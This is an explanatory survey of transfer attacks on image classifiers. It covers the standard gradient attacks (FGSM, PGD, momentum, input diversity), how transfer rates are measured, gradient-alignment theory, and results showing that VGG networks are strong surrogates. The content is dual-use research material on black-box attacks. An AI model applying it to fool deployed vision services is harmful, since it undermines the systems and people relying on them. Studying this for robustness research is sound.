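# How network architecture affects the transfer of adversarial examples between CNNs, vision transformers and MLP models

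## Surrogates, targets and the architectures compared

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is a pattern of small changes to pixel values, often too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported an effect called transfer, in which an image altered to fool one network often fools a second, even when the second has a different number of layers or learned from a separate set of training images.

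Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. In one test on handwritten digits, images computed to fool a small network raised the error of an even smaller one from 0% to 20.3%, while random noise of larger average size left that error at 0%. So the smaller network's errors came from the particular pattern of the changes, which was computed without using that network.

The attacker computes the adversarial example on one network, the surrogate, and sends it to a separately trained network, the target. Transfer matters because the standard attacks need the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image. Computing that gradient requires the network's weights, which companies rarely publish. An attacker without the weights can send the target many trial images and learn from its answers, but this is slow and easy to notice. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers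 to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) allowed one such attack 10,000 queries per image. With transfer, the attacker computes the image on a downloaded public network and sends it to the target once. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) fooled the commercial service Clarifai.com this way without knowing its model or training data.

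### Computing the example

The loss $L(x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label $y$ of image $x$. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attack may make to any single pixel value. Some papers state the budget on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and others as a fraction of that range, so a budget of 16 in one paper is the same as 0.063 in another. A common upper limit on the budget is 16, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) chose in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

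The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near $x$. A small change $\eta$ then gives a loss of roughly $L(x,y) + \eta^{\top} \nabla_x L(x,y)$. Each pixel may move by at most $\varepsilon$, so the loss increases most when every pixel moves the full distance in the direction of its gradient's sign, regardless of the gradient's size.

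The straight-line approximation gets worse as the image moves away from $x$. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps of size $\alpha$ and computed the gradient afresh at each one. This is the iterative version, I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\}$$

The clipping function returns any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps it between 0 and 255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the same procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD):

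$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ projects the image back to the nearest point of the region $x+S$, which stays centred on the original image. With a per-pixel budget, this projection is the same as clipping. The practical differences are small. Mądry and colleagues started from random points inside the region, and PGD permits steps large enough to reach the region's edge before the last iteration.

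All of these attacks are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label by taking steps that lower the loss for that label. Targeted examples are much harder to transfer. Liu and colleagues found that those computed on a single network with the methods then available almost never made another network predict the chosen label.

More steps make an attack stronger on the surrogate but not necessarily on the target, since the image can come to depend on peculiarities of the surrogate's weights. Two additions have become standard remedies. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced momentum, which steps along a running sum of past gradients instead of only the latest one. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced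 input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image before some of the gradient computations.

The choice of attack can greatly affect how well adversarial examples transfer. Xie and colleagues generated examples on one convolutional network, Inception-v3, and tested them on its successor, Inception-v4, with a maximum perturbation of 15. FGSM fooled the target on 23.5% of images and I-FGSM on 14.8%. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its rate to 36.6%, and adding input diversity as well raised it to 63.9%. Since these differences came from the attack alone, a comparison of architectures means little unless the attack stays the same.

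### Measuring transfer

The transfer rate is the share of examples made on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. Mahmood and colleagues define it over $m$ images that both networks classify correctly before the attack:

$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[C_j(A_{C_i}(x_k, y_k)) \neq y_k\right]$$

$C_i$ is the surrogate, $C_j$ is the target, and $A_{C_i}$ is the attack computed on the surrogate. The bracket equals 1 when the target misclassifies the altered image and 0 otherwise.

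The transfer rate covers only images that both models classify correctly before the attack, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose the surrogate classifies all 100 test images correctly, but the target misclassifies 20 of them without any attack. If the attack then fools the target on 16 of the other 80, the transfer rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%. Counting every wrong answer over all 100 images gives 36%, assuming the attack does not correct any of the original mistakes. More generally, a target with clean error $e$ and true transfer rate $t$ has an apparent rate of $e + (1-e)t$, so an "attack" that changes nothing has an apparent rate of $e$.

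In the early results of Szegedy and colleagues, most of the apparent transfer between two linear classifiers was probably the target's ordinary error. The target was deliberately crude and misclassified 21.2% of its training images even without perturbation. It misclassified 22.7% of the adversarial examples made on the other linear classifier, and also 22.7% of images with heavy random noise.

This bias distorts comparisons between architectures because it inflates the transfer rate more for less accurate targets. Mahmood and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found clean accuracies from 74.5% to 85.4%. If an attack transferred to the least and most accurate of these networks at the same true rate of 20%, an unfiltered count would give about 40% and 32%. The less accurate network would seem more vulnerable to transfer only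 because it misclassifies more clean images.

Studies differ in how they choose test images and report results. Xie and colleagues kept 5,000 images that every network in their study classified correctly, and Liu and colleagues did the same with 100. Liu and colleagues' tables give the target's remaining accuracy, so a lower number means more transfer. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) required only that all their surrogates classify the images correctly. They stated no such condition for the targets, so their figures may include mistakes the targets would make without an attack. Mahmood and colleagues chose 1,000 images separately for each pair of models and reported the best of three attacks.

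Even after filtering, some targets can be easier to fool than others. Networks can classify the same image correctly by different margins, and a correct prediction with a smaller margin is easier to overturn.

### The architectures

Most of the networks in this literature belong to three architecture families, which differ in how they combine information from different parts of an image. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide small filters across the image, so each output depends on a neighbourhood of pixels and the same weights apply everywhere. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and use self-attention to combine them. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) models also start from patches, but combine them with fully connected layers.

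VGG, the simplest of the CNNs, is a stack of 3×3 convolutions (13 in VGG-16 and 16 in VGG-19) followed by three fully connected layers. Each layer feeds only the next, so the gradient has a single route back to the image. The Inception networks run convolutions of different sizes in parallel and concatenate their outputs.

ResNet adds a way around. Each of its blocks computes

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$$

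where $f$ is a small group of convolutional layers called the residual module, and the bare $z_i$ is the skip connection, which carries the block's input past those layers unchanged. The gradient can then return through the module or around it. DenseNet takes the idea further by passing each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in the same block, joined together instead of added. Some networks borrow across these lines: Inception-ResNet puts skip connections around Inception blocks, and Big Transfer (BiT) models are ResNets pre-trained on a larger dataset, with a different normalization.

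The vision transformer (ViT) turns each image patch, typically 16×16 pixels, into a vector called a token. In every layer, self-attention replaces each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, using weights computed from the image itself. A small MLP then processes each token separately. Skip connections run around both steps. DeiT has essentially the same design as ViT, but its developers trained it on ImageNet alone with heavy data augmentation, and in some versions with a CNN as teacher. Swin restricts attention to small windows, shifts the windows from layer to layer so that information can spread between them, and merges neighbouring tokens in deeper layers.

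MLP-Mixer keeps the transformer's tokens but replaces attention with an MLP that mixes information across tokens, using weights that are fixed after training. A second MLP works within each token. ConvNeXt is a CNN with many of a transformer's details, including a first layer that cuts the image into patches. Hybrids combine the families, often by using a CNN to compute the features that a transformer takes as its tokens.

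| Architecture | How it combines image regions | Stem (first layers) | Usual normalization | Activation | Skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 3×3 convolutions | 3×3 convolutions | none, or batch | ReLU | no |
| Inception-v3 | parallel convolutions | small convolutions | batch | ReLU | no |
| ResNet | convolutions | 7×7 convolution, max-pooling | batch | ReLU | yes, added |
| DenseNet | convolutions | 7×7 convolution, max-pooling | batch | ReLU | yes, joined |
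| ViT, DeiT | attention over all tokens | 16×16 patches | layer | GELU | yes, added |
| Swin | attention within windows | 4×4 patches | layer | GELU | yes, added |
| MLP-Mixer | MLP across tokens | 16×16 patches | layer | GELU | yes, added |
| ConvNeXt | 7×7 convolutions, one per channel | 4×4 patches | layer | GELU | yes, added |

Several of the components in the table affect the gradient directly, which is why they come up in explanations of transfer.

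Batch normalization rescales each channel of a layer's output using that channel's mean and variance over a batch of training images, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training it uses stored averages, so during an attack it multiplies and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. Layer normalization computes its mean and variance from the current image, even after training, and in a transformer it does so separately for each token.

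ReLU, the usual activation function in older CNNs, passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Its derivative is therefore 1 or 0, so no gradient passes through an inactive unit. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that lets small negative values partly through.

Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. During backpropagation, the gradient reaches only the position that held that value.

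### What architecture would have to predict

The question is how well the architectures of two networks alone can predict the transfer rate in each direction. The two rates often differ considerably. In the ImageNet tests of Mahmood and colleagues, examples made on a ResNet-50 fooled a BiT model of the same depth 55.3% of the time, compared with 24.7% in the other direction.

The transfer rate from a surrogate to a target reflects three factors. Source strength is how well the surrogate's examples fool networks in general, and target weakness is how easily examples from other networks fool the target. Pair affinity is how far the transfer rate is above or below what those two factors predict. The claim that similar architectures share adversarial examples is about pair affinity. A high transfer rate between two ResNets does not establish it, because one may simply be a strong surrogate and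 the other an easy target.

Published networks also rarely differ in architecture alone. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines transfer across models with "varying architectures and training data", and in most tests both vary. Mahmood and colleagues' ViT and BiT models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than standard ImageNet, while their conventional ResNets were not. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the pre-trained models reached 97.5% to 99.1% accuracy and the ResNets about 93%. A low transfer rate between a ViT and a ResNet in that study could therefore reflect attention, the extra data, the gap in accuracy, or a combination of these.

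The surrogate's training also affects transfer. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing, the main component of input diversity, hurts transfer instead of helping it when the surrogate was trained to resist adversarial examples. ViT and DeiT differ less in training, but their architectures are nearly the same, so any large difference in how their examples transfer must come mostly from training.

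## What first-order theory predicts about transfer between two networks

The straight-line approximation behind FGSM also gives a prediction about transfer. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss at the same clean image. FGSM on the surrogate changes the image by $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s)$, so the target's loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_t \approx \varepsilon \, g_t^{\top} \mathrm{sign}(g_s)$$

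FGSM on the target itself would raise the loss by $\varepsilon \lVert g_t \rVert_1$, the most the budget allows to first order, where $\lVert g_t \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. The ratio of the two measures how well the surrogate is aligned with the target:

$$a_{s \to t} = \frac{g_t^{\top} \mathrm{sign}(g_s)}{\lVert g_t \rVert_1}$$

The alignment is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel and −1 if they have opposite signs at every pixel. Pixels where the target's gradient is larger count for more. An alignment of 0.2 means that 60% of the target's gradient, by absolute value, falls on pixels that the surrogate's step moves in the harmful direction, and 40% on pixels that it moves the opposite way.

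*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this result for several kinds of budget. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel, the best step follows the surrogate's gradient itself, and the alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Most studies report this cosine, even when their attacks use sign steps.

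### Why transfer can be stronger in one direction

The effect of a sign step can differ between the two directions of transfer, even though the cosine between the gradients is the same in both. For example, networks A and B might have loss gradients $(4, -1, -1)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$ on a three-pixel image. A sign step computed on B raises all three pixels, which raises A's loss by $(4 - 1 - 1)\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon$ out of a possible $6\varepsilon$, an alignment of 1/3. A sign step computed on A raises the first pixel and lowers the other two, which changes B's loss by $(1 - 1 - 1)\varepsilon = -\varepsilon$ out of a possible $3\varepsilon$, an alignment of −1/3. A's examples therefore make B slightly more confident in the correct label, although the cosine between the gradients is positive, at 0.27.

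The asymmetry arises because the sign function discards the sizes of the surrogate's gradient entries. Most of A's gradient is on the first pixel, but its sign step changes all three pixels by the same amount, and B is equally sensitive to all three.

Even with a Euclidean budget, transfer can be stronger one way than the other. A step of length $\varepsilon$ along B's gradient raises A's loss by about $1.15\varepsilon$, while one along A's gradient raises B's loss by $0.47\varepsilon$. The relative effect is the same both ways, so the difference comes entirely from A's longer gradient. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) uses such differences in length to explain why transfer can be asymmetric even between two networks of the same architecture.

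### The target's margin

A transferred example can raise a target's loss without changing its predicted label. Suppose two targets each choose between two classes, so the predicted label flips when the loss passes $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. One target starts with a loss of 0.1 (90% confidence in the correct class) and the other with 0.5 (61%). If a transferred example adds 0.3 to both losses, the first target's confidence falls to 67% and it still classifies the image correctly, while the second's falls to 45% and it misclassifies the image.

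If $m_t$ is the rise in loss that flips the target's label, then an example with positive alignment transfers when

$$\varepsilon > \frac{1}{a_{s \to t}} \cdot \frac{m_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_1}$$

The second fraction is the budget that a direct attack on the target would need, so at an alignment of 1/3, the transfer attack needs three times that budget.

Gradient size alone is a poor measure of a network's vulnerability. Doubling all of a network's output scores doubles both the gap between the top two scores and the gradient of that gap, but doesn't change any image's label. Demontis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing gradient sizes across learning algorithms. In their tests, a weakly regularized logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

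An experiment by Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, suggests that transfer depends heavily on the choice of image. They trained one CNN on handwritten digits as the surrogate and 100 more as targets, changing only the random initial weights. They then made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images and recorded what share of the targets each version fooled. That share had a standard deviation of 0.18 over all the examples, but only 0.02 on average among versions of the same image. One would expect this if some images lie close to the decision boundary in nearly every retrained network. The experiment placed the examples very near the surrogate's boundary, so larger perturbations might give different results.

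### Separating the surrogate, the target and the pair

The theory gives a meaning to the three parts of a transfer rate. A surrogate is strong if its gradient signs align with those of many networks. A target is weak if a direct attack on it needs only a small budget, or if its gradient aligns with those of many surrogates. Pair affinity reflects any further alignment between two particular networks. For surrogate $i$ and target $j$, the split is

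$$t_{i,j} = \mu + u_i + v_j + w_{i,j}$$

where $\mu$ is the average rate, $u_i$ is source strength, $v_j$ is target weakness and $w_{i,j}$ is pair affinity.

Two networks give two transfer rates, one in each direction. Two rates are too few to determine the average, the difference in source strength and the difference in target weakness, so they give no information about affinity. Three networks give six rates for five such quantities, which leaves one degree of freedom to test for affinity. Six networks give 30 rates for 11 quantities, which leaves 19 degrees of freedom that can show a pattern.

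*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) includes a table of transfer rates among six ImageNet networks, measured with a budget of 15 on images that all six classified correctly. Four of its entries show how the split works. The VGG networks here use batch normalization, and the rates are for five-step I-FGSM, with one-step FGSM in parentheses.

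| Surrogate | Target: VGG-16 | Target: DenseNet-161 | I-FGSM average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 90.7% (58.8%) | 11.7% (13.8%) | 51.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 57.8% (41.0%) | 73.6% (38.5%) | 65.7% |
| I-FGSM average | 74.3% | 42.7% | 58.5% |

VGG-13 is 7.3 points below average as a surrogate and VGG-16 is 15.8 points above average as a target, so the predicted transfer rate from VGG-13 to VGG-16 is 67.0%. The actual rate is 90.7%, which gives the pair an affinity of 23.7 points. The two DenseNets have the same affinity, and the two mixed pairs fall short of their predictions by the same amount, because the four deviations in a two-by-two table always have the same size. With FGSM, the affinity is 10.6 points. Converting the rates to log-odds allows for the ceiling at 100%, and the affinity is still positive and still larger for I-FGSM.

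Transfer between networks with this kind of affinity can still be strongly asymmetric. In the same table, I-FGSM examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, while those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on 15.9%. Wu, Zhu and colleagues concluded that similar decision boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, since similarity is symmetric. Differences in how strong each network is as a source and how vulnerable it is as a target can explain the asymmetry.

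### Gradient alignment in small classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on images of the digits 8 and 9. They used linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, random forests and small fully connected neural networks, each with strong and with weak regularization. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images, limited the Euclidean norm of the perturbations, and repeated the experiment ten times.

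For each pair, they compared the cosine between the gradients with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a direct attack. The two measures were correlated, as the theory predicts, and the correlation was statistically significant. They confirmed the main findings on a very different task, detecting malicious Android apps from 5,000 yes-or-no features.

Regularization also affected how well models worked as surrogates and how vulnerable they were as targets. Within each type of classifier that Demontis and colleagues could attack directly, the weakly regularized version had larger gradients and was easier to fool. The strongly regularized versions were better surrogates on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. They attribute this to the strongly regularized models' smoother losses, which also varied less when the training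 sample changed. Transfer can therefore change at either end while the architecture stays the same. However, none of these models was a large CNN or a transformer.

The 2018 paper *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* found that the cosine almost perfectly predicted transfer between differently defended versions of LeNet, a small early CNN.

### Nearly orthogonal gradients on ImageNet

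On larger networks, the cosines between gradients are close to zero. Liu and colleagues compared three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, an early Inception network, on their 100 ImageNet images. The average cosine was 0.03 to 0.04 between ResNets, 0.02 between VGG-16 and each of the others, and 0.01 between GoogLeNet and the ResNets. They described the gradients as almost orthogonal. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to networks being nearly linear and having similar weights, and these results were evidence against extending that explanation to ImageNet.

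Yet a single step along the surrogate's gradient fooled the other networks on 75% to 93% of the images. The changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, but random noise of the same size fooled the networks on only 14% to 33%.

Part of the explanation is that a cosine of 0.02 is several times the size typical of two random directions, which is about 0.003 for a 224×224 image in three colours. A small alignment can also be enough for an attack to transfer if the budget is many times what a direct attack needs. Liu and colleagues found that optimized examples with a root-mean-square change of 1.2 to 1.6 always fooled the surrogate, but fooled the other networks at most 16% of the time. With a change of around 23, they fooled the others 61% to 95% of the time.

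The cosines still do not rank the pairs well by transfer rate. ResNet-50 had a lower cosine with VGG-16 than with the deeper ResNets, but it misclassified nearly as many of VGG-16's one-step examples (85%, compared with 87% and 89%). With 100 images, differences of a few points could be chance. The wrong labels were more clearly related to architecture. When optimized examples from VGG-16 fooled both ResNets in a pair, the two gave the same wrong label 29% to 40% of the time, compared with 13% to 23% for pairs from different families.

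Liu and colleagues also mapped where five networks correctly labelled one image, of an anemone fish, on a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The five boundaries lay close together, and all were nearer to the image along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. So networks can have nearly orthogonal gradients at the clean image and still change their labels in similar places farther away, though a plane through a single image is only an illustration.

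### Where the linear approximation fails

The same image shows that gradients at the starting point can be misleading. Moving backwards along VGG-16's gradient should make the correct label more likely, but the image also reached the boundary sooner this way than in the random direction. In another test, Liu and colleagues moved an image along VGG-16's gradient, and ResNet-152's prediction alternated between right and wrong several times. A linear classifier that starts out correct can switch from right to wrong only once along a straight line.

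The first term that the linear approximation omits is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H_t \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $H_t$ describes how the target's gradient changes near the image. Doubling $\delta$ doubles the linear term but quadruples this one, so curvature matters more for the large perturbations common in transfer tests. *TRS* (2021) proves a lower bound on transfer that rises with the similarity of the two networks' gradients but loosens as the networks become less smooth. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) also derives a lower bound from smoothness and gradient similarity.

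Attacks with many steps depend on more than the gradients at the clean image. Ignoring clipping, the target's loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_t \approx \alpha \sum_k g_t(x_k)^{\top} \mathrm{sign}(g_s(x_k))$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the surrogate alone determines the path $x_0, x_1, \ldots$. Extra steps help if the gradients stay aligned along that path. In the table above, they raised transfer from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 from 38.5% to 73.6%, but lowered it from VGG-13 to DenseNet-161 from 13.8% to 11.7%. Wu, Zhu and colleagues also found that small-scale irregularities in the surrogate's loss reduce transfer, and that averaging its gradient over a neighbourhood of the image improves it.

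Adversarial examples can transfer between networks even when their average gradient cosine is negative. *FlyHack* (2026), a study outside ordinary image classification, compared 50 models of the fly visual system and six small CNNs. CNNs of the same size, trained from different random starts, had an average gradient cosine of −0.08, yet their examples transferred at a rate of 0.50 under a fixed budget. Many images may have had positive cosines despite the negative average, but one could not have predicted this transfer rate from the average alone.

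### Similarity of internal activations

Another approach is to compare the networks' internal activations. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) does this for 20 CNNs using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, CKA records which input images produce similar activations, then compares these patterns between layers of two networks. Averaged over layers, the scores ranged from 0.32 between VGG-11 and DenseNet-201 to 0.57 between the compact networks SqueezeNet and MNASNet. A second score, averaged only over layers at similar relative depths, ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and was high within the VGG, ResNet and RegNet families.

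Neither score was consistently related to transfer. Klause and Bunzel tried four correlation measures and found some association for AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets, but none for the ResNets and RegNets. SqueezeNet was most similar to MNASNet, yet transfer between them was among the lowest.

They also trained a decision tree to predict transfer rates from the similarity scores and each network's number of layers. For untargeted black-box attacks, which use only a network's outputs, 74% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rate. For untargeted PGD and FGSM, only 1% were, and its squared error was 19% higher than that of always predicting the average. The black-box result is weak evidence that similarity predicts transfer, because those rates barely varied, averaging 94% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The tree could also have used the number of layers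 to distinguish individual targets, whose average vulnerability ranged from 68% to 87%.

The transfer rates call for caution because direct attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average, less often than many of the transferred ones, although direct attacks should normally be stronger. CKA also measures something different from the alignment in the theory, because two networks can group clean images in similar ways and still respond differently to small changes in pixels. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) avoids this gap by using transfer itself as the measure of similarity.

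## Pairwise tests among convolutional networks and the strength of VGG

Separating a source network's overall strength from its affinity with particular targets requires transfer rates among many networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measured these rates for all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet CNNs, more than any earlier study. VGG-16 and VGG-19, two of the oldest and simplest networks in the set, were the strongest surrogates. Later studies have found the same with some attacks but not others, and there are several competing explanations.

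### The 18-network study

The networks came from seven families: AlexNet (an eight-layer CNN from 2012), VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet (small networks for phones) and NASNet (designed by an automated search). Their accuracy ranged from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet. Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set, dropped those that the surrogate misclassified, and attacked the rest with FGSM, I-FGSM, C&W and EAD-L1. The last two attacks search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate by a chosen margin. C&W measures that change by its Euclidean length, and EAD-L1 also counts the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

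Adversarial examples from the two VGGs transferred best under all four attacks, targeted and untargeted. Examples from most other networks transferred well only within the same family. With I-FGSM at the largest budget, transfer between networks of different depths in the ResNet, DenseNet or VGG family was close to 100%, but transfer to other families could be much lower. Transfer could also be very lopsided, with VGG-16's examples fooling Inception-v2 far more often than the reverse.

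These results point to pair affinity among the ResNets and among the DenseNets, whose examples worked much better within the family than outside it. For VGG, they point mainly to source strength. Su and colleagues suggested that an attacker could identify an unknown network's architecture by testing which family's examples fool it most often. VGG's examples would be little help because they fool nearly every network.

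Su and colleagues used very large budgets, with $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.3. They give the pixel range, 0 to 1, only for C&W and EAD-L1, but if FGSM and I-FGSM used the same range, these budgets are 26 to 77 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with the usual limit of 16. According to the curve they fitted to their results, a direct targeted attack with I-FGSM needs a change of only about 0.011 for NASNet and 0.038 for AlexNet. A budget of 0.3 is 8 to 27 times these changes, so by the first-order formula an example could transfer even between networks with weakly aligned gradients. VGG's examples also transferred very well at 0.1 and 0.2, but even 0.1 is above the usual limit.

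The networks also took images of different sizes. Resizing an adversarial example greatly weakened it, so Su and colleagues cropped it to its centre when the target took smaller images and added a white border when the target took larger ones. Cropping a 299×299 image to 224×224, for example, removes 44% of the image, along with the perturbation in that area. An example padded from 224×224 to 299×299 keeps its whole perturbation, but the white border alone might cause the target to misclassify it. Both effects could favour surrogates with smaller inputs, such as VGG, which takes 224×224 images.

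Su and colleagues selected images only by whether the surrogate classified them correctly, so a target's ordinary mistakes count as transfer. This is unlikely to explain VGG's lead, because all the surrogates were tested on much the same targets. If anything, it slightly understates the lead. The images that VGG classifies correctly are probably easier than those NASNet classifies correctly, so targets should make fewer ordinary mistakes on them.

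### A replication with and without batch normalization

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, avoided several of these problems. They kept only images that both networks classified correctly and used 40-step PGD with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. On CIFAR-10 they compared ResNets with VGG-11 and VGG-19, each with and without batch normalization. All CIFAR-10 images are the same size, so they did not need to crop or pad them. They averaged results over five training runs of each network.

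VGG examples still fooled ResNets more often than ResNet examples fooled VGGs. The same happened on CIFAR-100 and, to some extent, on ImageNet, where transfer was much lower overall. Ravikumar and colleagues recommended VGG to attackers because its average transfer rate was high on every dataset, and noted that Petrov and Hospedales had seen the same in 2019.

The difference between the two directions could mean that VGG is the stronger source or that ResNets are easier to fool. Ravikumar and colleagues concluded that both were true. They found that ResNets had high average rates as targets on every dataset, and advised defenders to avoid ResNets.

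They also measured transfer between copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights. The rates below are for PGD on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten copies. SGD and Adam are two standard methods for updating weights during training.

| Network | Trained with SGD | Trained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.9% | 98.2% |
| VGG-11 | 58.6% | 51.8% |
| VGG-11 with batch normalization | 83.0% | 49.1% |

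Adversarial examples made on plain VGG-11 transferred to other copies of VGG-11 much less often than those made on ResNet-18 transferred to other copies of ResNet-18. This is consistent with the finding that VGG is a strong surrogate, because the target changes along with the surrogate here, and ResNets are easy targets. The table also shows how much training matters, since batch normalization raised VGG-11's transfer rate by 24 points with SGD but lowered it by 3 points with Adam. A comparison that uses only one training method could therefore be misleading.

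The way Ravikumar and colleagues counted also makes VGG-11 look stronger. They divided by the number of examples that fooled the surrogate, whereas Su and colleagues divided by all the examples. C&W found adversarial versions of 8,477 images for the SGD-trained VGG-11, but PGD found them for only 7,039. If the examples that failed on the surrogate also failed on the target, including them in the denominator would lower VGG-11's transfer rate from 58.6% to about 49%.

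The ranking reversed with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change needed to cross the surrogate's decision boundary. VGG-11's examples fooled its copies 15.8% of the time, and ResNet-18's only 5.5%. But the changes computed on VGG-11 were about 70% larger in Euclidean length. When an attack stops at the smallest change that works, a surrogate that is harder to fool produces larger changes, which tend to transfer better. This could explain some of VGG's lead under C&W and EAD-L1 in the 18-network study, since VGG-16 needed larger changes than more accurate networks such as NASNet. It can't explain VGG's lead under FGSM, because every surrogate had the same budget.

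### VGG-16 and ResNet-152 under the same attacks

*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) reports results for VGG-16 and ResNet-152 as surrogates on ImageNet images with a budget of 16. The table shows the average accuracy remaining on two groups of targets, so lower numbers mean more transfer. One group is Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The other is three Inception-type networks trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. Neither group contains a VGG or an ordinary ResNet, so neither surrogate was tested against its own family.

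| Attack | Inception targets: from ResNet-152 | Inception targets: from VGG-16 | Adversarially trained targets: from ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained targets: from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97.7% | 97.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| FGSM | 60.9% | 38.5% | 76.5% | 59.1% |
| I-FGSM | 86.4% | 76.7% | 91.4% | 86.5% |
| Momentum | 43.8% | 22.3% | 72.6% | 49.0% |
| Input diversity | 17.7% | 17.6% | 60.7% | 40.4% |

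VGG-16 was clearly a better surrogate than ResNet-152 with FGSM and with momentum, at a much smaller budget than in the 18-network study. With input diversity, its lead disappeared on the ordinary Inception networks. An attack can therefore use ResNet-152's gradients to fool these targets about as well as VGG-16's, but the simpler attacks find less effective perturbations, perhaps because they overfit to ResNet-152.

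On the adversarially trained targets, VGG-16 kept a 20-point lead even with input diversity. A better attack therefore does not remove VGG's advantage on every target, and testing only ordinary targets would have missed the advantage that remained.

### VGG against current targets

Two recent tables that include VGG surrogates give opposite results. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) introduces an attack that edits an image through the internal code of a generative model instead of pixel by pixel. Its average success rate over a set of CNNs and vision transformers was 98.4% with VGG-16 as the surrogate, 92.4% with ResNet-152 and 89.9% with ResNet-50. The paper attributes VGG's result to simpler, more generic features. With BFA, an older attack that targets a network's internal features, VGG-16's success rate ranged from 30.4% to 100% across nine networks. Examples made on VGG-16 therefore don't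 transfer reliably to every network, and a high average may depend on the attack.

VGG comes last in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), which uses several surrogates from one family at once. The rates below are for its standard ensemble attack. The defended column averages four targets, two adversarially trained and two with other defences. DenseNet-121 is one of the targets, so the DenseNet ensemble has an advantage there.

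| Surrogates | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | Swin-B | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets | 99.1% | 61.8% | 48.7% | 83.4% |
| VGGs | 95.6% | 52.9% | 43.5% | 71.1% |
| DenseNets | 99.9% | 66.0% | 53.5% | 85.2% |

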